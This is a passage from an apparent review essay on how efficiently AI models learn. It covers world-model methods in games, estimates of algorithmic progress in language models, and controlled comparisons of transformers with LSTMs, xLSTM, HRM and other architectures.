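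EfficientZero V2, by Wang and colleagues (2024), uses more computation per example to learn Atari games. It learns a compact model of each game and searches through possible actions in that model before it moves. It also revisits old experience with its latest model to learn more from it. In a standard test of 26 games, with about two hours of play per game, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark.

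The results varied from game to game. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, mostly ones that call for quick reactions and reward the player often. In Demon Attack, it scored 23,000 to the human's 2,000. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before earning anything, it scored 100 while the human scored nearly 70,000, perhaps because people start with better priors.

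Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), applies the idea to the open-world game Minecraft. It first learned a simulator of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, about five months of waking life. It then practised entirely inside that simulator, and became the first system to obtain diamonds without playing the real game while learning. Earlier systems that imitated human players used 100 times as much data and did much worse. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included keyboard and mouse records, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it had learned from the full records about how those actions affect the game.

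Knoche thinks language models could gain a lot from the same approach, because most of their reinforcement learning uses only attempts they have actually made. But developers concentrate that training on mathematics and programming, where running code takes less computation and is more reliable than imagining the result. The gain should be larger in tasks where real attempts are slow or expensive. Nobody has yet shown a learned simulator that covers anything like the range of situations a language model deals with.

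Driving gives some reason for caution, since Waymo and Tesla already train their systems in learned simulators and still rely on far more driving than a teenager gets. One reason may be that the computers in the cars are small. Another, suggested by one of Knoche's readers, may be that people plan in larger steps. Someone driving to work thinks about which road to take, not about each movement of the wheel, while most of these systems predict and plan one small action at a time.

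### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doubts that any of this explains why people need so little data. His example is AlphaZero, which learned chess from about 40 million games against itself. He says he would still consider the 40 million games important even if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally. Simulated games count as experience because they take time and computation.

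People also have to spend time on them. Someone playing chess in their head, or going over an embarrassing moment from school, pays little attention to what is happening around them. Byrnes argues that for people, imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it. He says the same of training on a text four times. These methods are useful to an engineer who has plenty of compute and little data, but Byrnes considers them largely irrelevant to comparing brains with AI.

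One reply is that people could replay their experience during sleep or without noticing. One reader suggested that mental simulation might be mostly unconscious and orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes found this implausible but didn't have time to explain why. At normal speed, eight hours of replay a night would add only 50% to sixteen hours of waking experience. To multiply a person's experience by 100, replay during those eight hours would have to run about 200 times faster than life.

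The objection is weaker against other uses of compute. A larger network, or a group of networks that each learn something different from the same sentence, does more computation per word without having to pause its input. The brain may well do this. By age 18, a person has taken in Patel's 200 million words, and the brain has performed about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters, if it used all of them, would take 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, about 100 times less. Carlsmith's full range puts the brain anywhere from roughly equal to the model to 10,000 times higher, and much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with words.

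So people may learn from fewer words partly because their brains do more computation on each one. But known methods save little data for the computation they add. The Slowrun ensemble used thousands of times the usual computation per token to reduce the data needed by a factor of ten. If the brain needs thousands of times less data with only a hundred times the computation, it must use that computation much more effectively. That would support the argument from the brain, although it depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much the brain computes.

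### How much of the gap this covers

Multiplying all these savings together would overstate the total, because many of them overlap. For example, the Slowrun result already includes the benefit of large networks, and repeating a text has some of the same benefit as rewriting it. The best measured saving for learning language from scratch is about tenfold. If the same factor held for a 15-trillion-token corpus, a model would still need 1.5 trillion tokens, or 15,000 times the number of words a 12-year-old has heard.

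A very generous estimate might include another factor of 1.5 for cellular automata and 20 for synthetic documents, though Yang and colleagues' method achieved less than 20. The combined factor would be 300, which still leaves a 500-fold gap.

But much of that gap exists because large models learn things no child knows. The gap in learning from a few examples, a factor of 50 to 100 or more, is more telling. A tenfold saving would reduce it to roughly five to ten, and the saving in the generous estimate could eliminate it. But the savings may not carry over to learning from a few examples, because they come mostly from measurements of average loss. Kim and colleagues' other tests covered science, everyday physics and mathematics, not rare grammar or new words. The Slowrun ensemble's loss matches that of a model trained on a billion tokens, but the circuits for learning from a few examples normally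 form only after 2.5 billion.

In some video games, existing methods have closed the data gap, at least with human players who get two hours of play. They did it by using more computation for each real experience, as nearly all the methods here do. Cellular automata are the clearest exception, but they save only a modest amount of data. Knoche expects the reliance on computation to grow as researchers use up the easy improvements, with further savings in data requiring more and more compute.

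There may be more of these easy improvements left than usual, because AI companies have had little reason to look for them. While new text was plentiful, collecting more of it was cheaper than learning more from each page. But Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by only 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

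## How much of past progress came from architecture?

In little more than a decade, language models went from barely forming coherent sentences to answering questions for hundreds of millions of people. Over that time, developers changed the models' architecture, training data and compute, often all at once. If architectural changes produced much of the improvement, another could plausibly produce more.

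### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets. They gathered about 231 language models published since 2012 that either the models' developers or they themselves had tested on the same few collections of text. For each model, they recorded the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data.

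They then added the date to the Chinchilla scaling law. In their version, every year of progress multiplies a model's effective parameters and effective tokens by fixed factors, so a newer model performs like an older one that was larger and had more text to learn from:

N_eff = N × e^(g × years) and D_eff = D × e^(h × years)

Fitting the formula to the models gives g and h. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the published version, they give a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

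If the compute needed halved every eight months, the gain over nine or ten years would be about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues, who gave that figure for 2014 to 2023, called the extrapolation naive and said they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Later papers usually quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.

The transformer's estimated gain was 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them by their logarithms, so a 100-fold gain counts as half of a 10,000-fold one. By that measure, the transformer accounted for about a fifth of the total.

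Parker Whitfill, an economist of AI progress, found that the estimate relies on all developers having equally good methods in any given year. If the best methods tend to go with unusually large or small budgets, the estimate is biased. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of his paper's estimate.

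### Taking a transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. The researchers took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Compute saved by the modern choice |
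|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each layer | Rescaling them after the layer | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, an update rule that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of the order of tokens | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU, an older one | 1.17 times |
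| A simpler formula for rescaling | The older formula | 1.09 times |
| Any common schedule for shrinking the update steps | Another common schedule | Less than 1.05 times |

The improvements also helped less in combination than their separate effects suggested. Judging by those effects, undoing the changes to the non-linear step, the rescaling, the encoding of order and the schedule should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues undid all of them at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains reported for individual tricks is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

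The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains when the modern transformer was compared with an older architecture, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times less.

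Gundlach and colleagues also added generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts layers. The total still came to a factor of only about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### The transformer's growing lead

They found most of the missing factor when they repeated the comparison at different model sizes. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. One set of transformers was modern, and the other, which they call "retro", had components like those used in 2017.

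To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the two curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77. Hernandez and Brown had found something similar in 2020. In their comparison, a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 recurrent network to translate English into French equally well.

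The advantage grows because the transformer's curve is steeper. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the text's entropy, from the loss and found that the remainder fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. (These exponents are for total compute, so they are smaller than the ones for parameters or tokens separately.) The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, so nearly all of the change in slope came with the original design rather than the next six years of refinements.

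This is the best precedent for people who hope to beat scaling with a new architecture. The LSTMs and transformers were trained on the same text with the same objective, and changing the architecture was enough to steepen the curve. The experiment may understate the effect, since the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which gave the transformers little chance to benefit from using much earlier text.

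### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose researchers invent a new design in year 0 and never improve it. The part of the loss above the entropy of text falls with compute C as C^−0.06 for the old design and C^−0.09 for the new one. We measure C in multiples of the year-0 budget, at which both designs have 3 units of this loss. Budgets then grow fourfold a year, close to the historical rate.

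An old model needs compute C′ to match a new model that uses compute C, where C′^−0.06 = C^−0.09. This gives C′ = C^1.5, so the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C = C^0.5. Since C quadruples every year, the gain doubles every year.

| Year | Budget | Loss above entropy, old design | Loss above entropy, new design | Compute the old design needs to match the new one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
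| 2 | 16 | 2.54 | 2.34 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.15 | 1.82 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1.82 | 1.42 | 262,144 | 64 |

If we compare each year's model with the old design, methods seem to become twice as efficient every year, even though nobody has had a new idea since year 0. If we use the new design from year 0 as the baseline instead, we find no progress in methods. A university group whose budget stayed at 1 would get no benefit from the invention and might well dismiss it.

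Gundlach and colleagues find the same contrast in their own curves. As budgets grow, the advantage of a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

Ho and colleagues may have measured something like this. Their formula applies the same yearly progress factor to models of every size, so if the transformer's lead grew with larger budgets, the formula could count that growth as new progress each year. One commenter on an essay by Byrnes wasn't convinced, because the data include models of many sizes from after 2018, which should help separate the effects of time and compute. But time and compute rose together in those years, so their effects are hard to separate in practice. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents could change, and these predicted the left-out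 models almost as well. Their data therefore can't settle whether progress came from a series of small inventions or from one large invention whose value grew.

### What makes up the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold, about 15% of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

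| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains in the top two rows depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total. Only one of them, the transformer, is a change of architecture. The other corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between network size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger networks. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' later Chinchilla rule, the developer would use roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

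The mistake made little difference in small models. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. They calculated these gains rather than measuring them in an experiment. The calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, and it uses constants published in 2022 that contain the fitting error Besiroglu and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues had estimated a similar gain, of two to four times.

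The transformer's 352-fold gain is even less certain. The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extending the curves to about 100,000 times more compute. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls an extrapolation this long heroic and notes that the relationship between gains and scale could change at larger scales.

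Small errors in the exponents also change the total substantially. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The ICML 2026 listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930 from an earlier version, twice the current total. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published advice on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

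The claim that the transformer's lead over LSTMs grows is better supported, since the experiments show it directly at small sizes and the translation result fits with it. How much the lead kept growing after 2017 is mostly guesswork, because hardly anyone trained large LSTMs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

By this reckoning, the mixture of experts is the largest change in architecture since the transformer. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token.

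Gundlach and colleagues didn't test these models, because they are difficult to train at small sizes. Instead, they surveyed other papers and estimated a gain of at most 2 times, the same at every scale. The research organisation Forethought disputes this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), citing two later studies in which the gain increases with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* puts the gain at 7 times at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* puts it at 20 times at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

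Those two studies agree that the gain grows with scale but differ widely on its size, since one finds a larger gain than the other with a hundredth of the compute. If the gain were 7 at the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues' total would rise to almost 12,000, closing most of the gap with 22,000. But some of the better ways to scale the number of experts date from 2024 or later, so Gundlach and colleagues left them out. These methods can't explain progress up to 2023, though they do suggest that the transformer was not the last architectural change whose value grows with scale, and that a constant factor of two is too low for the newest models.

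### Two very different tallies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes, who expects a brain-like method to overtake language models, estimates how much researchers have gained since the transformer. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2 for everything they missed. These multiply to a gain of less than 10 times since 2018, or around 30% a year.

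This count covers only the core learning algorithm, which includes the optimiser as well as the architecture. Byrnes counts better data and hardware tuning separately. He excludes inventions that let models handle much longer texts because he doesn't know how to quantify them. He also excludes training methods that give models new abilities, such as reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning.

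He wrote the essay quickly and says he is "not remotely an expert" on the subject. His original figure was 3 to 5 times, and he raised it after readers objected. One reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including the optimiser Muon, which the reader thought was worth a factor of two by itself. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that the gains from such techniques would shrink when the techniques are combined, but nobody has measured by how much.

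Dario Amodei's estimate is far higher. In 2025 he guessed that better methods gave a gain of "maybe ~4x/year". He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds what he calls compute multipliers. Many give a gain of about 1.2 times, some about 2, and occasionally one gives about 10. A fourfold gain every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000 times.

Another of Byrnes's readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and may think it used to be slower. Byrnes replied that three of the rare tenfold multipliers alone multiply to 1,000, so Amodei must believe the total over seven years was at least about 3,000. That is still hundreds of times Byrnes's own count.

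Part of the difference comes from what each includes. Amodei counts running a model more efficiently on its chips, and Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other, and then gets back to 60%. That last step is a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the new chips as extra compute shouldn't count it again as better methods. Published figures for large training runs, which one reader compiled, fit this account. Developers used 30% of peak capacity on a single chip in 2019, and around 40% on clusters of 16,000 to 32,000 chips in 2024 and 2025.

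Amodei may also have meant to include better data, as some readers assumed, though Byrnes doesn't think Amodei's wording suggests it. Amodei also knows Anthropic's unpublished findings, while Byrnes has never trained a language model. Byrnes's count is a reasonable reading of the public evidence on architecture and optimisers, but the companies may have made larger gains that they haven't published.

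### Separating architecture from data and hardware

To check his count, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Karpathy, nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop over seven years might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips and 8 from better training text.

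These factors are only a plausible guess, chosen to multiply to 600, and Byrnes says he didn't check them in detail. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that hardware became about 10 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. That would leave a factor of 60 for everything else, compared with the 100 Byrnes allows. Still, the example shows how a 600-fold drop in cost could include only a modest contribution from architecture.

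Patel and Han measured the effect of data more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published training recipe, which includes the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

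Replacing the 2019 text with the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the newest one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate savings. The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the effect of moving away from LSTMs. For the years since that move, the factor of 3.7 agrees well with Byrnes's estimate of less than 10.

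The result may exaggerate the importance of data. Nearly all the tests were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favour training on text filtered for educational value. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering helps small models most, because they have little room to store anything useless. The data gains may also not be relevant to the 22,000-fold estimate, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed texts, and better training data lowers that loss much less than it raises test scores.

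Gundlach got a higher figure for methods from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as possible, using fixed data and eight graphics chips. He estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year from GPT-2 in 2019, or around 30 by 2026. Changes to the architecture, such as new connections between layers, contributed the most, although this breakdown relies on an AI model's sorting of the entries into categories. Better use of the chips added only about 10% between 2024 and 2026.

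Thirty is three times Byrnes's limit. Some of the difference probably comes from tricks that work only for a model of that size, and the competition's founder has said some are unlikely to scale. But Gundlach also thinks his earlier experiments missed some real improvements. Those experiments predict a gain of 2.85 for 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's trend implies 6.77.

Differences between real models are harder to explain. One of Byrnes's critics pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two open families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. The critic saw no obvious algorithmic explanation in DeepMind's paper. Byrnes answered that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books to draw on. Data or unpublished know-how could be responsible, and nobody outside DeepMind can run the experiment that would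 show which.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) says that leading developers have begun to adopt larger architectural changes again since 2024, after two years of mainly scaling up models and data.

Patel and Han think the main value of work on architecture has been to make larger training runs possible, by preventing the numbers inside a network from exploding or its memory from running out. Their experiment could hardly detect this benefit, because most of the old recipes still work at 10¹⁹ FLOP. In a run large enough to make an old recipe fail, no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value.

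## Have newer designs beaten the standard transformer at equal cost?

Developers of new architectures have recently reported compute savings of 20-fold and 432-fold over existing models. If the new architectures were responsible, these gains would rival the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. But both figures compare a new model with other developers' models, which were trained on different text, so measuring the architecture's contribution requires a more careful comparison.

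### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers train both designs on the same text with the same compute and tune each with equal care. They repeat the comparison at several scales, because a lead can grow or vanish, and measure performance on a broad range of tasks as well as loss. They also change one component at a time to check that the new component causes the gain.

Few academic groups can afford all this, and companies rarely publish their failed attempts. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform with a standard procedure. Researchers first train a new design and a baseline at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and fit a scaling law to each. They then train a version with a billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and test it on mathematics, science questions, reading and long documents. They compare only finished runs, because the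 ranking can reverse late in training. Wang and colleagues used about 11 times as much compute to find good settings for one such model as to train it once.

Poor tuning can make a new design look worse or better than it is. Chen and colleagues, who ran the repeated-text experiments described earlier, trained one new design with the best settings for a standard transformer, and its advantage stopped growing with scale. When they kept every design's settings fixed as the models grew, the new designs looked better than they were, because the fixed settings hurt the standard transformer most.

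### Growing a transformer as it trains

A September 2026 study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to meeting all these conditions. They claim that changing a transformer's structure can improve its scaling exponent, so that the saving grows with compute.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running total. Because the total keeps growing, later layers change it by a smaller and smaller fraction, and some may end up doing very little. Chen and colleagues divide the stack into an opening, a middle and a closing part, and change it in three ways:

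- A boundary operator, placed where one part meets the next, scales the running total back to a standard size and adds in the output of the opening part again. This takes almost no extra computation.
- Recursion runs the middle part more than once for each token, using the same parameters every time.
- Model growth starts with a shallower network and doubles the number of passes through the middle part somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. The added passes can reuse the same parameters or get their own copies, which then learn separately. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the extra depth might be wasted early on.

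They tuned eight versions separately and trained them on the same text. The table shows how many times less compute six of the new versions needed to match a standard transformer's loss. The figures for recursion without growth, and for recursion with growth at the smaller budget, were calculated from ratios Chen and colleagues report.

| Change to the standard transformer | Saving at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Saving at 10²⁰ FLOP |
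|---|---|---|
| Extra layers only | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 times | 1.25 times |
| Boundary operator and recursion | 1.10 times | 1.26 times |
| Boundary operator and extra layers | 1.19 times | 1.34 times |
| Boundary operator, recursion and growth | 1.12 times | 1.36 times |
| Boundary operator and growth with separate copies | 1.30 times | 1.55 times |

Recursion adds nothing to the boundary operator on fresh text, but the experiments with repeated text showed that it helps when text is scarce. Growth helps most on fresh text.

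The savings grow with scale, but slowly. With growth and separate copies, the exponent for total compute rises from about 0.111 to 0.117, so the saving increases by roughly a tenth each time compute increases tenfold. For the same increase in compute, the exponents fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the transformer's lead over the LSTM multiplies by about 2.4.

Chen and colleagues also found that leaving out any part of the boundary operator reduced the saving for the version with extra layers from 1.34 to less than 1.2. The operator still helped when they made networks wider without making them deeper, but its advantage stayed constant. This supports their explanation that the operator makes better use of deep layers. Recursion has done less well in other controlled studies. According to Chen and colleagues, Schwethelm and colleagues found that more recursion made models strictly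 worse at equal depth, once they had chosen the best model size and amount of data.

### The 20-fold claim

The main result comes from a model that grows from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters during training. It scored 0.3865 on CORE, a set of 22 tasks on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, from 2020, has an estimated score of 0.3852. Training the new model took 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, while training that version of GPT-3 took 2.31 × 10²², about 19 times as much.

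Most of that ratio is not due to the new design. According to Chen and colleagues' fitted curves, a standard transformer with the same modern text and training would need only 1.8 times as much compute as the new model to reach the same loss, and about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much to match the CORE scores of the various GPT-3 models. Other changes since 2020 account for the remaining factor of five to ten.

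Better text could explain much of this. Chen and colleagues trained the model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 compared with FineWeb, a broader collection. But FineWeb is also newer than GPT-3, so the full effect of newer data could be much larger, as Patel and Han's twelvefold saving from replacing 2019 text suggests. Chen and colleagues call the comparison with GPT-3 "indicative rather than a controlled comparison", partly because GPT-3's CORE score is someone else's estimate.

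Even the 1.8 relies on extrapolation, since they didn't train a standard transformer at that budget. But the new model's loss was slightly better than their curve had predicted, which is some reason to trust the curve. The best-supported result is the measured saving of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Replacing attention with a running memory

Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Several newer designs return to a fixed-size memory like the LSTM's, so doubling the text's length only doubles the computation.

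xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At equal compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss throughout the range they tested, which extended to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is 850 times the largest budget at which Chen and colleagues compared designs directly.

xLSTM's advantage seems to come from cheaper steps and not from learning more at each step. Because its memory takes less computation than attention, the same budget pays for a larger network. The best models of both types fell close to a single line when Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size, and they used about the same number of tokens. So xLSTM does little to close the data gap with people.

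The test also favoured xLSTM somewhat. Both designs used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's, and the transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design. A newer transformer with its own tuning might narrow the gap. Three of the five authors work for NXAI, which publishes the project's code.

Another design with a running memory, RWKV, did worse than a transformer in a smaller comparison. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained both on the same text and tuned the learning rate (the size of the update steps) for each. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the transformer reached a loss of 2.67 and RWKV 2.84. Interpolating between the transformer's results suggests that RWKV needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The gap in loss stayed nearly constant across the four compute budgets they tested. They used passages of 1,024 tokens, an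 eighth of the length in Beck and colleagues' main experiments, so a running memory had less chance to save compute.

Many developers now combine full attention with layers that keep a running memory of fixed size. Wang and colleagues' ArchSpace paper describes such hybrids as a mainstream choice. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for example, has three running-memory layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for every full-attention layer. The attention layers can still look up exact details that the fixed memory may have lost.

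As a baseline for future tests, Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. They also trained one of OLMo3, in which three out of four layers attend only to nearby tokens. After the final stage of training, Qwen3.5 averaged 46.3 on their general tests and OLMo3 averaged 40.5. But they tuned the settings only for Qwen3.5, and OLMo3 used 16% less compute, so they don't treat the scores as a direct comparison. Also, neither model is a standard transformer with full attention in every layer. The popularity of hybrids suggests that developers find them worthwhile, perhaps because they are cheaper to run on long texts, but it isn't evidence of how much training compute they save.

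Text length also matters for NESTOR, a design from October 2026. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares it with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which is harder to beat than an ordinary transformer. If both designs have the same scaling exponents, as the paper's calculation assumes, NESTOR's saving would grow with text length but not with the compute budget.

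### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

If the brain has a better architecture, copying some of its features might help. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which imitates the way the brain works at several speeds by combining a slow network for planning with a fast one for details. With only 27 million parameters, it scored 41% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, the first in the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests.

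ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, investigated the result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small model, but its two-speed structure wasn't the main reason. When ARC Prize replaced that structure with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the score came within about five points of HRM's, even though the transformer wasn't tuned. HRM used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

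A loop that feeds each answer back into the network for correction mattered much more. A single round of correction added 13 points, and allowing eight loops in total doubled the one-loop score. Training on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle mattered even more. A model trained only on those examples, without seeing the answers it had to produce, still scored 31% on the public set. HRM therefore has to train on a puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle, while a person just looks at them.

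Sapient has since applied the design to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model for about $1,500. They report that it is competitive with open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that took 96 to 432 times as much compute to train. But their model learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, and its training objective counted only errors in the responses. According to Chen and colleagues, some of this text was synthetic. If larger models wrote it, the comparison leaves out the compute used to train those models.

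The HRM-Text paper includes a fairer test. All the models below were trained with nearly the same amount of compute, about 10²¹ FLOP, and on the same kind of text. The scores are percentages on MMLU (the exam questions used to test Chinchilla) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter transformer, predicting all the text | 40.6 | 48.4 |
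| The same, predicting only responses | 47.7 | 69.8 |
| The same, with attention running both ways within the instruction | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| 3-billion-parameter transformer with both changes | 56.7 | 75.7 |
| 1-billion-parameter HRM with both changes | 60.7 | 84.5 |

Changing the objective and the direction of attention added about 13 points on MMLU, while replacing the better of these transformers with HRM added only four. Since a transformer trained on the same small budget achieves most of HRM's performance, most of the 96- to 432-fold saving must come from the text and the method of training. HRM still has an advantage, especially in mathematics, but a test at one budget can't show whether it would grow or shrink with scale.

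The table also supports the suspicion that the brain's advantage could lie in its objective, because changing what the model had to predict helped more in these results than changing its architecture. But the new objective prepares a model specifically for answering questions, so it may be less useful for other tasks.

### BDH-CQ

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway. The model builds on an earlier Pathway design, described in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), that has a working memory about as large as its set of parameters. The designers borrowed several features from the brain, including sparse activity and memory that changes continually.

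BDH-CQ reads the solved examples of a puzzle and updates its memory after each one. It then works on the new puzzle through repeated internal steps, without writing out its reasoning. Unlike HRM, it doesn't train on the examples that come with the test puzzles, so it comes closer to what a person does.

It solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with two attempts at each, for $0.0007 a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 a puzzle, or about $0.008 after a price cut. The strongest models solve nearly all of these puzzles but cost much more.

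BDH-CQ's cost is remarkable, but it is weak evidence about the architecture. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that cost from the rental price of a chip, while Luna's figure is what OpenAI charges customers. BDH-CQ also trained specifically on puzzles of this kind, whereas Luna is a general-purpose model. Crediting the architecture would require comparing BDH-CQ with a transformer of the same size trained on the same puzzles, and ARC Prize's experience with HRM suggests that such a transformer might do nearly as well. BDH-CQ's exact design and training recipe are proprietary. The auditors who confirmed its score are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's parameters.

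Some of the paper's other experiments show that the model is far less flexible than a person. In one, it had to sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was almost always right with up to five bars but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight, though a person who had understood the rule would have little trouble with more bars. Adding an example with eight bars raised the score on a similar test from 0 to 13 out of 24.

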